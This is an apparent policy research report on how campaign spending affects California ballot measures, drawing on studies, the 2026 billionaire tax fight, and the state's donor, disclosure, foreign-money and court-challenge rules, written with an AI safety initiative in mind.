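A sponsor who can't get an acceptable deal has to win the vote, and political scientists disagree about how much money helps. For decades, most of them believed that money could defeat a ballot measure but could seldom pass one. If that were true, a donor would do better to qualify a measure and bargain than to pay for a campaign. Later studies suggest that a sponsor's spending works about as well as an opponent's, although some of their methods are less reliable than their precise figures imply.

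### The older finding

Early researchers grouped initiatives by which side had spent more and counted how many in each group passed. *Corporate campaign spending and initiative outcomes in California* (Thomas, 1988) reports two such counts, by Daniel Lowenstein and David Magleby, and adds Thomas's own. Magleby and Thomas treated spending as lopsided if one side spent at least twice as much as the other.

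| Study | California initiatives | Passed when sponsors spent far more | Passed when spending was similar | Passed when opponents spent far more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowenstein (1982) | 26, from 1968 to 1980 | 38% | n/a | 11% |
| Magleby (1984) | 51, from 1954 to 1982 | almost half | about a quarter | about an eighth |
| Thomas | 32, from 1976 to 1986 | 69% | 50% | 8% |

Measures that faced heavy opposition spending almost always failed, while heavy spending in support did not guarantee victory. Many scholars concluded that only the opposition's money worked. *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann 2005) quotes one assessment that proponents' spending is "largely wasted."

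The counts don't clearly show that money only defeats measures. Most initiatives in the two older studies failed, so the results should be compared with the usual pass rate, not an even chance. In Lowenstein's data, 27 percent of all initiatives passed. The pass rate was 11 points higher for those with heavy support spending and 16 points lower for those with heavy opposition spending. In Magleby's data, heavy support spending roughly doubled the chance of passing compared with an evenly matched contest, and heavy opposition spending halved it.

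Thomas also fitted a straight line to his 32 initiatives. A measure whose sponsor did none of the spending would get about 35 percent of the vote, and each percentage point of total spending that came from the sponsor would add 0.23 points. A sponsor would therefore need about 65 percent of all spending, or nearly two dollars for every one the opponents spend, to reach half the vote. But spending explained only about 30 percent of the variation in results.

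The stronger case for the older view came from regressions, which estimate the effect of each side's spending while holding other factors constant. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan (1998) and Elisabeth Gerber (1999) used this method. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010) applied it to 329 California propositions from 1976 to 2004 and found the same pattern. An extra $1 million of opposition spending cut a measure's chance of passing by 4.1 percentage points, while an extra $1 million of support raised it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These are 1982–84 dollars, each worth roughly $3.50 today.

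Sponsors may have reasons to spend on a measure even if the money does not help it pass. Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups and found that many backed measures to send a signal to legislators, draw attention to an issue or satisfy their members. She also found that money from citizen groups helped measures more than money from business did. An AI safety campaign would have no product to protect, so it might count as a citizen group in her sense, though opponents would probably point to its donors' wealth.

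### Why the older method misleads

The regressions treat spending as random, but sponsors decide how much to spend partly based on how likely they think they are to win. Donors to a candidate may back a sure winner in the hope of influence later. An initiative offers its backers no such influence, so they spend when it might fail and have little reason to spend heavily on one that will pass anyway.

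For 34 California initiatives between 1998 and 2004, de Figueiredo and colleagues compared each side's spending with the first Field Poll, taken about three months before the election. Sponsors spent about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer to even the race was in that poll. Opponents' spending had no clear link to the early margin. The researchers suggest that opponents wait to see how far support falls on its own before committing money.

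This can hide the effect of money. Suppose, for example, that each $1 million a sponsor spends adds one percentage point to the yes vote, opponents spend nothing, and four sponsors know what result they would get without a campaign.

| Invented measure | Yes vote without a campaign | Sponsor spends | Actual yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | $1 million | 59% |
| B | 53% | $2 million | 55% |
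| C | 46% | $6 million | 52% |
| D | 40% | $8 million | 48% |

Measure C passes only because its sponsor spent $6 million. But a researcher who saw only the last two columns would find that the biggest spenders did worst. The best-fit line for the four measures falls by about 1.4 points for each extra $1 million, although each million actually added a point. Lowenstein suspected something like this in 1982, when he argued that measures with heavy support spending are probably less popular from the outset.

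Combining initiatives with measures from the legislature adds to the distortion. Between 1976 and 2004, California's legislature needed a two-thirds vote to put a proposal on the ballot, so most of its proposals already had support from both parties. Supporters spent an average of less than $500,000 on these proposals, and 70 percent passed. Supporters of initiatives spent an average of $3.6 million, and 43 percent passed. In a pooled sample, the measures with less supporting money therefore pass more often, for reasons that have little to do with advertising.

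### Two ways of correcting for it

*Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann 2006) studies television advertising on California ballot measures from 2000 to 2004. Campaigns bought different amounts of advertising in different media markets, so Stratmann could compare votes on the same measure in counties that saw different numbers of ads. His method, two-way fixed effects, allows for some measures being more popular everywhere and for some counties voting yes more often on everything. If Fresno County saw more "yes" ads on a measure than San Diego County, he can check whether Fresno's yes vote was higher, relative to San Diego's, than the usual gap between the two would predict.

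He found that both sides' advertising had a substantial effect and that supporters' ads were at least as productive as opponents'.

De Figueiredo and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that the usual gap in support between two counties can change with the subject. Fresno voters might favor a farm water measure more than other measures, and the campaign might buy more ads there for that reason. Fixed effects for each county and each measure don't remove this problem. A separate fixed effect for each county on each measure would, but it would leave no differences to study, because each county votes on a measure only once. The data also covered only 18 initiatives in five media markets, and television accounted for only 38 percent of total spending. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than its size.

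De Figueiredo and colleagues instead used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much a campaign spends but don't otherwise influence the vote. Their instruments were how much companies stood to gain or lose, and whether the gains and losses fell on one to three industries or on many. Companies with more at stake give more money but can't vote. The three researchers separately rated each of 137 initiatives and used the middle rating. They then predicted each side's spending from these ratings and other factors, and used the predictions in place of the actual figures.

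With this correction, the asymmetry disappears. For an initiative with average spending, an extra $100,000 in support (about $350,000 today) raised the chance of passing by 1.45 percentage points, and the same amount in opposition lowered it by 1.93 points. The difference is not statistically significant.

There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- The instruments are weak. Economists often look for an F-statistic, a measure of how well the instruments predict spending, of at least 10. The equations that predict spending have F-statistics of 2.12 for sponsors and 1.94 for opponents, and those cover every variable in the equation, not only the instruments. Weak instruments can produce estimates that are far from the truth and look more precise than they are.
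- The stakes for industry may affect votes directly. The authors themselves argue that measures with narrow benefits for an industry start out unpopular. If voters dislike such measures whatever the advertising, the method probably understates what sponsors' money achieves, so this flaw does not rescue the older finding.
- The result depends on the sample. When the authors looked at vote shares for all 137 initiatives, support spending had no significant effect. It had one only when they kept the 102 measures that finished between 35 and 65 percent.
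- In presidential election years, neither side's spending had a significant effect. The authors could only guess that presidential campaigns drown out the rest. California's next general election, in November 2028, is a presidential one.

The paper estimates that in closer races, $100,000 moves the vote by about 0.9 points in either direction. That sum is about $350,000 in today's money. If the estimate still held, $350,000 would move some 120,000 of the more than 13.5 million ballots that the Los Angeles Times reported for November 2026, at roughly $3 per vote. That looks too low. The model uses the square root of spending, so each additional dollar does less than the one before, and its coefficient for these races implies that an extra $100,000 in an average campaign moves the vote by only about a quarter of a point. That is about 33,000 votes, at roughly $10 each. Even $10 is optimistic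 for a large campaign, because returns keep falling as budgets grow.

### An experiment in Oregon and four decades of Swiss votes

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose at random who sees the campaign. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, studied a statewide mail program that a political action committee ran in Oregon in 2008. The experiment randomized by precinct and involved about 18 percent of the state's households. The mail shifted votes both for and against initiatives, but did not change whether people turned out or completed their ballots. The results suggest that two initiatives would have passed if the committee had not campaigned against them.

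This is the best evidence that a campaign can change the outcome of an initiative, because it doesn't depend on an instrument or on assumptions about counties. It covers only one committee, one state and one election, and it tested mail, not the television advertising that dominates large campaigns. Mail may work unusually well in Oregon, where people vote by mail and can read a leaflet alongside the ballot. California also mails a ballot to every eligible voter, so the result may apply better there than in states where most people vote at polling places.

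Swiss evidence also suggests that both sides' money works, but that it matters less than who supports a measure. Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava (2021), in *Can't buy me votes?*, analyzed 323 national votes between 1981 and 2019, and 60 recent votes canton by canton. They measured spending by newspaper ads, weighted by readership, because Switzerland bans political advertising on television and radio. To control for the expected result, they used the combined electoral strength of the parties that sided with the government, which politicians can see before the campaign starts.

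In the canton data, an extra 1,000 francs moved the vote by 0.05 points when the government's side spent it and by 0.09 points when its challengers did. In a canton of average size with turnout of about 45 percent, that is very roughly 23 francs a vote for the government and 13 for challengers. The challengers in an initiative are normally its sponsors, so sponsors' money went further than opponents' money, the reverse of the older American finding. The proposed explanation is that the government's position is already well known, so challengers gain more from extra publicity. In the same data, when the government's side outspent its challengers, each further franc bought less.

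The size of the party coalition behind the government mattered far more than either side's spending. The government's side won 126 of the 139 votes on initiatives. In California, the governor and the parties can also take positions, but they don't have to, and voters get fewer cues, so advertising may matter more there. For an AI safety donor, an endorsement from a governor or a major party could be more valuable than a large advertising budget, and opposition from a prominent ally could be very hard to offset with spending.

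### How support falls during a campaign

California initiatives usually lose support before the vote. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the first Field Poll with the final vote on initiatives where one side spent more than twice as much as the other.

| Initiatives, 1998–2004 | First poll | Election day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors spent more than twice as much (16) | 55.4% | 50.2% | −5.2 points |
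| Opponents spent more than twice as much (11) | 51.1% | 40.2% | −10.9 points |

Even the well-funded initiatives lost about five points of support on average, and the outspent ones lost twice as much. The table doesn't prove that money caused the difference, since a badly designed measure may both lose support and attract wealthy opponents. As a benchmark, initiatives that won had started with an average of 57 percent support among decided voters.

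Support can also rise. Proposition 64, a 2004 measure to limit lawsuits over unfair business practices, had 21 percent support in its first Field Poll and passed that November. Proposition 71, a $3 billion bond for stem cell research on the same ballot, led by only 45 to 42 percent in an early poll. Its supporters spent $35 million and its opponents spent less than $625,000, and it won with 59.1 percent.

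Few studies have tested why arguments against a measure persuade so well. One likely reason is that supporters have to defend the whole text, while opponents need only one clause, cost or unknown consequence that worries people. Magleby thought one-sided opposition spending was most effective when voters knew little about the subject and had no settled opinions. In 2026, John Matsusaka said research finds that money can't change people's values on core issues such as abortion but can exploit uncertainty, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Few voters have settled opinions about how to regulate frontier AI models, so an AI safety measure would be more vulnerable to opposition spending than one on abortion.

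Voters who know nothing about a measure have little reason to vote for it, so keeping quiet wouldn't solve the problem. Thomas found that voters were generally more aware of initiatives when campaigns spent more on them. A week before the 1982 election, 57 percent of voters had not heard of a tax measure on which the two sides had spent about $1.2 million.

### The billionaire tax and its two countermeasures

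California's most expensive contest of 2026 was over Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth backed by the health care workers' union. Its opponents campaigned against it and put two countermeasures on the ballot. According to the titles in the California Secretary of State's *2026 ballot measure contribution totals* (2026), Proposition 41 would have required audits of programs funded by new special taxes and limited some new state taxes. Proposition 42 prohibited certain retroactive taxes and new state taxes on personal property.

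Proposition 42 was the more direct threat to the billionaire tax, because it would have cancelled the tax if it passed with more votes. Its supporters presented it as protection for everyone's savings and retirement accounts, which were easier to defend than billionaires' fortunes.

| Measure | Outcome | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40: one-time tax on billionaires | Failed | 47.2% |
| Proposition 41: audits and limits on new taxes | Failed | n/a |
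| Proposition 42: ban on new personal property taxes | Passed | 51.3% |
| Proposition 3: permanent tax on high incomes | Passed | n/a |

The percentages are from preliminary counts. The Proposition 40 figure is the Associated Press count of November 9, and the Proposition 42 figure is from CBS News' *California Proposition 42 passes*. Proposition 40 lost by 5.6 points, which would be about 750,000 votes if everyone who cast a ballot had voted on it.

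Proposition 42 still matters even though the tax it was meant to cancel failed. The union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't fund health care. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), any new attempt to tax personal assets would have to ask voters to nullify Proposition 42 as well. Likewise, if a safety campaign lost to an AI company's countermeasure, its next attempt could be harder.

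### Counting the opposition's money

Reports of how much the opponents spent differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Much of the money from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other wealthy donors went to one committee, Building a Better California, which opposed Proposition 40 and supported the two countermeasures.

- Jefferson Public Radio reported $378.4 million, the total that very wealthy opponents gave to fight the tax. Some of this went to Propositions 41 and 42.
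- The Los Angeles Times reported that Building a Better California alone spent at least $300 million on the three measures.
- The same newspaper put the total for opposing Proposition 40 and supporting the two countermeasures at more than $500 million, using disclosures up to November 17.

Counting only the money that committees reported against Proposition 40 would give a lower figure than any of these, because it would leave out the countermeasures. The Secretary of State compiles contributions by measure, so that figure is easy to find and misread. Adding up every committee's receipts can overstate the total, because money passed from one committee to another may be counted twice. Totals also depend on when they were reported. Jefferson Public Radio reported $102 million from Brin to the committee on November 9, while the Los Angeles Times later reported more than $130 million from him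 to all the committees opposing the tax.

The broad totals are a better measure of how much money the union was up against, because an ad for Proposition 42 was also an ad against taxing wealth. Supporters of Proposition 40 raised $33.5 million, so the opponents' $378.4 million was about eleven times as much. The imbalance in advertising was larger, because the union had spent nearly all its money on collecting signatures.

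### What the 2026 results can show

The defeat of Proposition 40 fits both the old view that money defeats measures and the newer view that a dollar is worth the same on both sides. Under either view, a campaign outspent eleven to one should expect to lose. The contest is also weak evidence about the value of support spending, because the union had so little left for a campaign. To show that opposition money is stronger, a researcher would need comparable measures whose sponsors had the same spending advantage and still lost. The sponsors of Proposition 71 had an even larger advantage in 2004 and won.

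Besides the money spent against it, the tax faced a split among Democrats and their allies. Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association opposed it, while the state Democratic Party and the labor federation supported it. Matsusaka said that voters start listening to counterarguments when their own side is divided. In a poll shortly before the election, 45 percent of voters preferred taxing billionaires more to fund public services, while 35 percent preferred keeping billionaires in the state. The measure itself had 46 percent support, short of a majority. Voters may have agreed with its aim but doubted its design, and an AI safety sponsor should expect similar doubts.

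The opponents' spending advantage was too large for earlier estimates to apply. If de Figueiredo and colleagues' formula for close races held at this scale, the two campaigns together would have reduced support for Proposition 40 by about 65 percentage points. The measure would have needed more than 110 percent support at the start to finish where it did. Most of the opponents' last $100 million probably changed very few votes.

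The same donors had mixed results when they supported measures. Proposition 42 passed narrowly and Proposition 41 failed, although both had wealthy backers. The billionaire physician Gary Michelson gave $68 million to support another measure on the ballot, a bond for immunology research, and it passed. These results show that measures with well-funded support sometimes pass, but not whether the money caused them to pass.

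Proposition 3 made permanent an existing tax on high incomes that was due to expire in 2031. Labor unions had expected to spend little on it because it had no sizable organized opposition. But polls showed support falling as voters saw ads against the billionaire tax and against taxes in general. SEIU California and its allies responded by spending $80 million, and the measure passed. Tia Orr, the union's executive director, told the Los Angeles Times that no one had assumed "we were going to have to invest that much to keep that thing afloat."

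If her account is right, opposition advertising damaged a measure it wasn't aimed at, and support spending repaired the damage. That would be weak evidence that support spending works as well as opposition spending. But hers is only one side's account, and the measure might have passed anyway. Voters had approved the tax in 2012 and extended it in 2016, so a yes vote kept a familiar tax in place. A new AI law would not have that advantage, and a campaign for one could be hurt in a similar way if companies ran ads against regulation in general.

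Rick Hasen, a law professor at UCLA, warned against drawing general conclusions about ballot spending from the 2026 election, because the tax was aimed at the richest people in California and provoked them to spend. An AI safety measure could also provoke its targets to spend, so the election may be a better guide for AI donors than for most other sponsors.

### Equal dollars and unequal odds

The evidence, on balance, suggests that a sponsor's dollar and an opponent's dollar have roughly similar effects. The Swiss study and Stratmann's work both suggest that the sponsor's dollar may do more. The Oregon experiment confirms that campaigns can move votes in both directions. None of the studies gives a figure reliable enough to use in a budget.

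Even if spending for and against a measure is equally effective, the sponsor has worse odds because voters in doubt tend to vote no. Opponents can also wait to see the polls before deciding whether to spend, while the sponsor has already paid for signatures.

The larger problem is that an AI safety law would attract opposition money without matching support, because it would impose its costs on a few very rich companies and spread its benefits across the public. In the 1998–2004 data, initiatives that imposed costs on one to three industries attracted about $15.4 million more opposition spending than others did, and initiatives that benefited one to three industries attracted about $15.6 million more spending in support. Donors can provide some of the missing support, which is the best argument for their involvement, but the companies can outspend almost any group of them.

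Diminishing returns help the poorer side a little. If the effect of money grows with its square root, as de Figueiredo and colleagues assumed, a sponsor who has spent $20 million gets about 1.7 times as much from the next dollar as an opponent who has spent $60 million. A sponsor therefore doesn't have to match its opponent's spending, but it does need enough to reach voters with its case. Beyond that point, the measure's starting support probably matters more than the next few million dollars.

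A donor can poll cheaply to check starting support before paying for signatures. Outspent initiatives lost an average of 11 points between the first poll and the election, so a sponsor who expects to be outspent two to one or more should look for at least 61 percent, and preferably more, in a poll that uses a realistic ballot title. A measure that polls at 52 percent before anyone has argued against it will probably lose, and its sponsor would do better to rewrite it or settle for a bill.

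## Who may give money, how much, and what must be disclosed

Donors may give any amount to a ballot campaign. By comparison, an individual could give a candidate for Congress only $3,500 per election in 2025–26. In the same period, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the investor John Doerr each gave more than $40 million to committees opposing California's billionaire tax, according to the Los Angeles Times. The law does restrict who may give, and it excludes many employees of AI laboratories because they are not US citizens.

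### Why ballot campaigns have no limits

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed limits on gifts to candidates because a large gift could corrupt the person who takes office, or appear to. Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Court voted five to four to strike down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on referendums that did not materially affect their business. Several banks and corporations had challenged the law because they wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax amendment. The Court reasoned that a popular vote on an issue doesn't carry the risk of corruption found in candidate elections.

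Massachusetts had also argued that corporate money would discourage ordinary citizens and that shareholders might disagree with the views their company paid to promote. The Court thought both concerns important but found no evidence for them in the case, according to a summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

The second ruling concerned Berkeley, California, which capped gifts to ballot measure committees (the registered bodies that raise and spend money for or against a measure) at $250. A group fighting a 1977 rent control measure accepted more than that from some donors, according to MTSU's *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley*. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the cap in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. City of Berkeley*, reasoning in part that voters would still know who was paying because the city required committees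 to identify their donors.

Lower courts still apply these rulings. In 2022 a federal judge permanently blocked a Florida law that would have capped contributions from out-of-state donors at $3,000 while an initiative was collecting signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns*.

The corruption argument applies better to a vote on a measure than to the bargaining that can come before it. When Uber and the trial lawyers withdrew their measures in June 2026 in exchange for a law, the money behind those measures influenced elected officials. The Court was not considering such trades.

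Two later rulings protect paid signature gathering. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Court unanimously struck down Colorado's ban on paying circulators, because asking a voter to sign a petition is political speech and the ban limited the amount of that speech. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), it struck down Colorado's rules that circulators be registered voters, wear name badges and have their individual pay reported. Colorado could still require sponsors to disclose who they were and how much they spent. Lower courts have disagreed on whether states may ban payment per signature.

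### The ways to give

Federal tax law treats spending on a ballot measure as lobbying, since the voters are acting as the legislature. Charities can therefore support or oppose ballot measures within limits, although they may not support candidates at all.

A personal gift to a ballot measure committee is the simplest route. It can be any size and is not tax-deductible. Whether the federal gift tax applies depends on how the committee is organized, which is worth checking before making a very large gift.

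A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit "social welfare" organization that may lobby without limit in support of its purpose. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible, but federal law has exempted them from gift tax since 2015. Donors whose shares have risen in value get a bigger advantage, because a 501(c)(4) can normally accept the shares and sell them without paying tax on the gain, if the company allows the transfer. If an early laboratory employee instead sold shares that cost almost nothing and gave the cash, federal and California taxes could take about 37 percent of the gain, so a $20 million gift would use up nearly $32 million of shares.

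Gifts to a public charity are deductible, but the charity can spend only part of its money on lobbying. Most charities that regularly lobby choose a formula that allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 of annual spending, falling in steps to 5 percent, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, and the ceiling applies to charities that spend $17 million or more. Charities that don't choose the formula must keep lobbying an insubstantial part of their work, and the law doesn't define "insubstantial" precisely.

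Under the formula, a petition generally counts as legislation only once it starts circulating. A charity can therefore pay for early policy research and drafting more easily than for signature gathering. It can also publish nonpartisan research after circulation begins. A donor who earmarks a gift for lobbying cannot deduct it.

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person or family, cannot in practice fund a campaign. Federal law taxes its lobbying spending at 20 percent, and at a further 100 percent if it doesn't correct the violation. It can fund nonpartisan research, and it can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

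A company can give without limit because of the *Bellotti* ruling. It cannot deduct the gift as a business expense.

### Foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving money in connection with a "Federal, State, or local election." The ban covers foreign governments, foreign companies, and people who are not US citizens, nationals, or permanent residents (green card holders). According to Steptoe's *Steps to Take as States Expand Foreign Influence Bans*, the FEC decided in a 2021 enforcement case that a vote on an initiative is not such an election. The FEC repeated that view in 2024.

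States have filled the gap with their own laws. Ballotpedia counts 19 with bans, nine of them enacted in 2025.

California has barred gifts from foreign governments, foreign companies and most noncitizens outside the country since 1997. Its legislature initially left out noncitizens living in the United States, after civil liberties groups objected. In August 2024 the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2024) advised a ballot measure committee that it could take a "sizeable contribution" from someone living in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers. Staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 953* (2025) that they knew of no evidence that such people were funding ballot campaigns, but the FPPC letter shows that at least one committee had planned to take such money.

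Since January 1, 2026, AB 953 has barred anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident from giving to a California ballot campaign, including during signature gathering, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 85320*. The law exempts people with current protection under DACA, the federal program for immigrants who arrived as children. It also bars gifts by the US subsidiary of a foreign company if the manager who decides on the gift is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

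A violation is a misdemeanor with a fine equal to the gift. Proposition 4, which mainly concerned public funding of campaigns, would have tripled the maximum fine, but voters rejected it in November, as LAist's *Prop 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding of California* (2026) reported.

It isn't certain that these bans are constitutional. In 2011 a federal court upheld the ban on visa holders' gifts to candidates but declined to say whether the same reasoning would cover spending on issues. Courts have since reached different results on different state laws:

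- Ohio's 2024 law also bars green card holders. A federal judge blocked that part, but an appeals court let the state enforce it from October 2024. In September 2025 the same court threw out the judge's order in a split decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ohio Can Bar Foreign Nationals’ Campaign Giving* (2025). The challengers dropped the case that November, so the ban remains in force without a final judgment.
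- In Kansas, a federal judge refused in 2025 to block a ban that exempts permanent residents. Kansas has no citizens' initiative, so for an AI donor the ruling matters mainly as a precedent.
- In Maine, a federal appeals court kept a 2023 law on hold in July 2025. The law also covered companies in which a foreign government owned 5 percent, and the court thought this silenced too many American companies. A similar law elsewhere could affect AI developers with large investments from foreign state funds.

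The Ohio and Kansas judges argued that ballot measures are closer to self-government than candidate elections because voters make the law themselves. In *Bellotti*, the Supreme Court treated the same directness as a reason for fewer limits on spending. The two positions are consistent only if foreign-money bans are meant to keep noncitizens out of lawmaking and have little to do with preventing corruption.

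Some states also look at where a donor's own money came from. In Missouri, anyone giving more than $2,000 must certify that they have not received more than $10,000 from foreign nationals within four years. Tennessee's threshold is $100,000. An AI safety nonprofit with British or Swiss donors could fail these tests even if it spent only American money on the measure. In Ohio, political committees that accept gifts from green card holders can no longer take part in elections, according to Belinski and Koegel (2025), though the state has issued guidance on how to comply.

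### Laboratory employees who are not citizens

The table shows who may give to a ballot campaign in three states that allow initiatives.

| Donor | California | Missouri | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green card holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| DACA recipient | Yes | No | No |
| Holder of a work or student visa | No | No | No |

An engineer on an H-1B visa cannot give any money to a California initiative campaign, even while it is gathering signatures. Passing the money through a colleague, a spouse or a nonprofit is also illegal, and so is knowingly serving as the go-between. The engineer can donate to a charity's general research on AI, and can volunteer for the campaign, since California doesn't count unpaid personal work as a contribution. An employee who expects a green card soon can give after receiving it. Noncitizens at a laboratory's London office face the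 same limits as visa holders, but US citizens there may give.

Campaigns should check whether donors are foreign before asking for money, because California also forbids soliciting or accepting foreign contributions. The FPPC first enforced the foreign-money ban in 2015, over a 2012 Los Angeles County measure on adult films. Two subsidiaries of a Luxembourg company had given about $343,000 to the campaign against the measure. The fines totaled $61,500, including $20,000 owed by the campaign committee and its treasurer for accepting the money. As of April 2025, the FPPC had brought no other such case, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections.

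### What California makes public

Anyone who gives $10,000 or more in a year becomes a "major donor committee" and must file reports of their own, according to FPPC's *Major Donor Committees* (2020). The campaign that receives the money has shorter deadlines:

- It must report a gift of $5,000 or more within ten business days, according to the FPPC calendar for November 2026.
- In the last 90 days before the election, it must report gifts totaling $1,000 or more from one source within 24 hours, as the San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Committee Reporting Requirements* explains.
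- Once it has raised $1 million, it must send the FPPC a list of its ten largest contributors within three business days, or two near the election. The commission posts the list within 48 hours.
- Its regular statements, due in July and September of an election year, itemize money received and spent.

Advertisements must also name the committee's three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. Voters are more likely to see these names than any filing. The requirement could help an AI safety campaign if its opponents' advertisements had to name AI companies, but the campaign's own advertisements would have to name its wealthy donors.

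The FPPC can impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation. It fined the Los Angeles County Fire Department the maximum, $85,000 for 17 violations, including missing advertising disclosures and late 24-hour reports, according to an FPPC list of cases. A fine of that size would hardly deter someone giving $20 million. A civil suit is a stronger deterrent because a court can order a violator to pay as much as the amount that went unreported.

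Nonprofits are the main way donors have tried to avoid disclosure. In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit gave $11 million to a California committee campaigning on two measures without revealing the source. California's Fair Political Practices Commission sued, and in 2013 the groups involved agreed to pay $1 million. Since 2014, state law has required a nonprofit to report donors if it raises money for a California campaign or spends more than $50,000 on campaigns in a year. If the donors gave for general purposes, the nonprofit attributes its campaign spending to the most recent gifts first. It doesn't name donors who prohibited political use of their money.

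### A $20 million gift

Suppose that a laboratory employee who is a US citizen gives $20 million on Monday, July 10, 2028, to a safety initiative certified for that November's ballot, and that the 2026 reporting rules still apply.

If the employee gives directly to the campaign committee, the committee must send its new list of top contributors to the FPPC by July 13, and the employee's name should be online by July 15. By July 24 the committee must also report the amount and the employee's occupation and employer. Its advertisements would then have to name the employee. The committee would have to report a gift made on or after August 9 within a day. The public would learn of either gift before voting, but opponents would have more time to use a July gift in their advertising.

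| Route | Amount the campaign could receive | Federal income tax deduction | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | $20 million | None | Name and employer within two weeks |
| 501(c)(4), given for the measure | $20 million | None | The nonprofit's name, and the employee's as the source |
| 501(c)(4), given earlier for general work | Up to $20 million | None | The nonprofit's name, and perhaps the employee's |
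| Public charity | At most $1 million a year under the formula | Worth up to about $7 million | The charity's name, and perhaps the employee's |
| Private foundation | Nothing | Yes, but small for private-company shares | The employee's name, in a tax return usually filed the next year |
| The employee's own company | $20 million | None | The company's name, and the employee's if it only passes on the money |

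The two uncertain entries depend on other donors. If the employee gave $20 million to a 501(c)(4) in 2026 and others gave it $30 million in 2027, a $20 million payment to the 2028 campaign would count as the later donors' money, and the employee's name might never be disclosed. The employee would also have had no say over whether the nonprofit spent the money on the measure, because an agreement to spend it that way would require disclosure.

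The charity's figure is also a maximum, since its other lobbying that year counts toward the same $1 million limit. The charity could spend the rest of the gift on AI research and public education, as long as this work didn't promote the measure. It makes sense for a donor who wants to fund both the campaign and the research to give a 501(c)(4) enough to pay for the campaign and make a deductible gift to a charity for the research.

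## Court challenges to voter-approved laws

Courts can strike down a law even after its sponsor has paid for a campaign and won the vote. Federal judges do not give a law extra protection for having been passed by voters. In the Berkeley case that ended limits on gifts to ballot measure committees, the US Supreme Court reasoned that voters, like legislatures, may not violate the Constitution. Opponents can also gain from a suit they eventually lose, because the law might go unenforced until judges rule.

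### Removal before the vote

California courts usually judge an initiative after the election, so that lawsuits don't disrupt the vote. They act earlier if a challenger claims that voters have no power to adopt the measure. In 2023 Governor Newsom and the legislature made that claim against the Taxpayer Protection and Government Accountability Act, a constitutional amendment that had qualified for the November 2024 ballot. It would have required a statewide vote on every new or higher state tax, on top of the existing two-thirds vote in each house. It would also have voided taxes and many fees adopted after January 1, 2022, unless governments re-enacted them under the new rules within a year.

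California citizens can amend the constitution by initiative but cannot revise it. Only a constitutional convention or a supermajority of the legislature can propose a revision, which voters must then ratify. In *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber* (Liu, 2024), the state supreme court unanimously held that a proposed tax measure was a revision because it would "substantially alter our basic plan of government." The court ordered the secretary of state to keep the measure off the ballot, and took no position on whether it was good policy.

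The ruling came on June 20, 2024, 16 months after the measure qualified and one week before certification. The sponsors lost what they had spent on signatures and any chance to trade the measure for a bill. Coupal (2024) complained on behalf of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, in *California Supreme Court Yields to Newsom and Legislature*, that the court had overridden 1.4 million voters. Thomas Hiltachk, the measure's proponent, later filed OpenAI's chatbot measure.

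Such removals are rare. The Daily Journal describes earlier ones in 1948 and 1999. An initiated statute about AI could not fail on this ground, since it would leave the constitution unchanged, but two other limits might catch it:

- An initiative must make law. In 1984 the court removed a measure that would have forced the legislature to ask Congress for a constitutional convention on a balanced budget. An initiative that told state leaders to seek an international AI treaty could fail for the same reason.
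- An initiative may not name a private corporation to perform a function. A sponsor who wanted METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to audit AI companies would have to write qualifications that METR could meet.

### State constitutional claims after the vote

Opponents can raise most state constitutional objections after the election too. South Dakota voters legalized recreational cannabis by constitutional amendment in 2020, with 54 percent in favor. A county sheriff and the head of the highway patrol sued, and Governor Kristi Noem, who opposed legalization, backed the suit. In 2021 the state supreme court struck down the whole amendment because it covered more than one subject. California's courts apply the single-subject rule more leniently, but they did strike down the clauses in Proposition 22 that would have restricted future laws on drivers' unions. Careful drafting can avoid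 most of these problems, but it can do less about the federal claims.

### Proposition 12 and products made in other states

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that burden such trade, even where Congress has passed no law. The limit matters for AI because a California law would affect models that companies train in other states and sell everywhere.

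The leading case concerns Proposition 12, California's 2018 initiative on farm animals. It bars sales in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Two farm groups sued, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of their suit.

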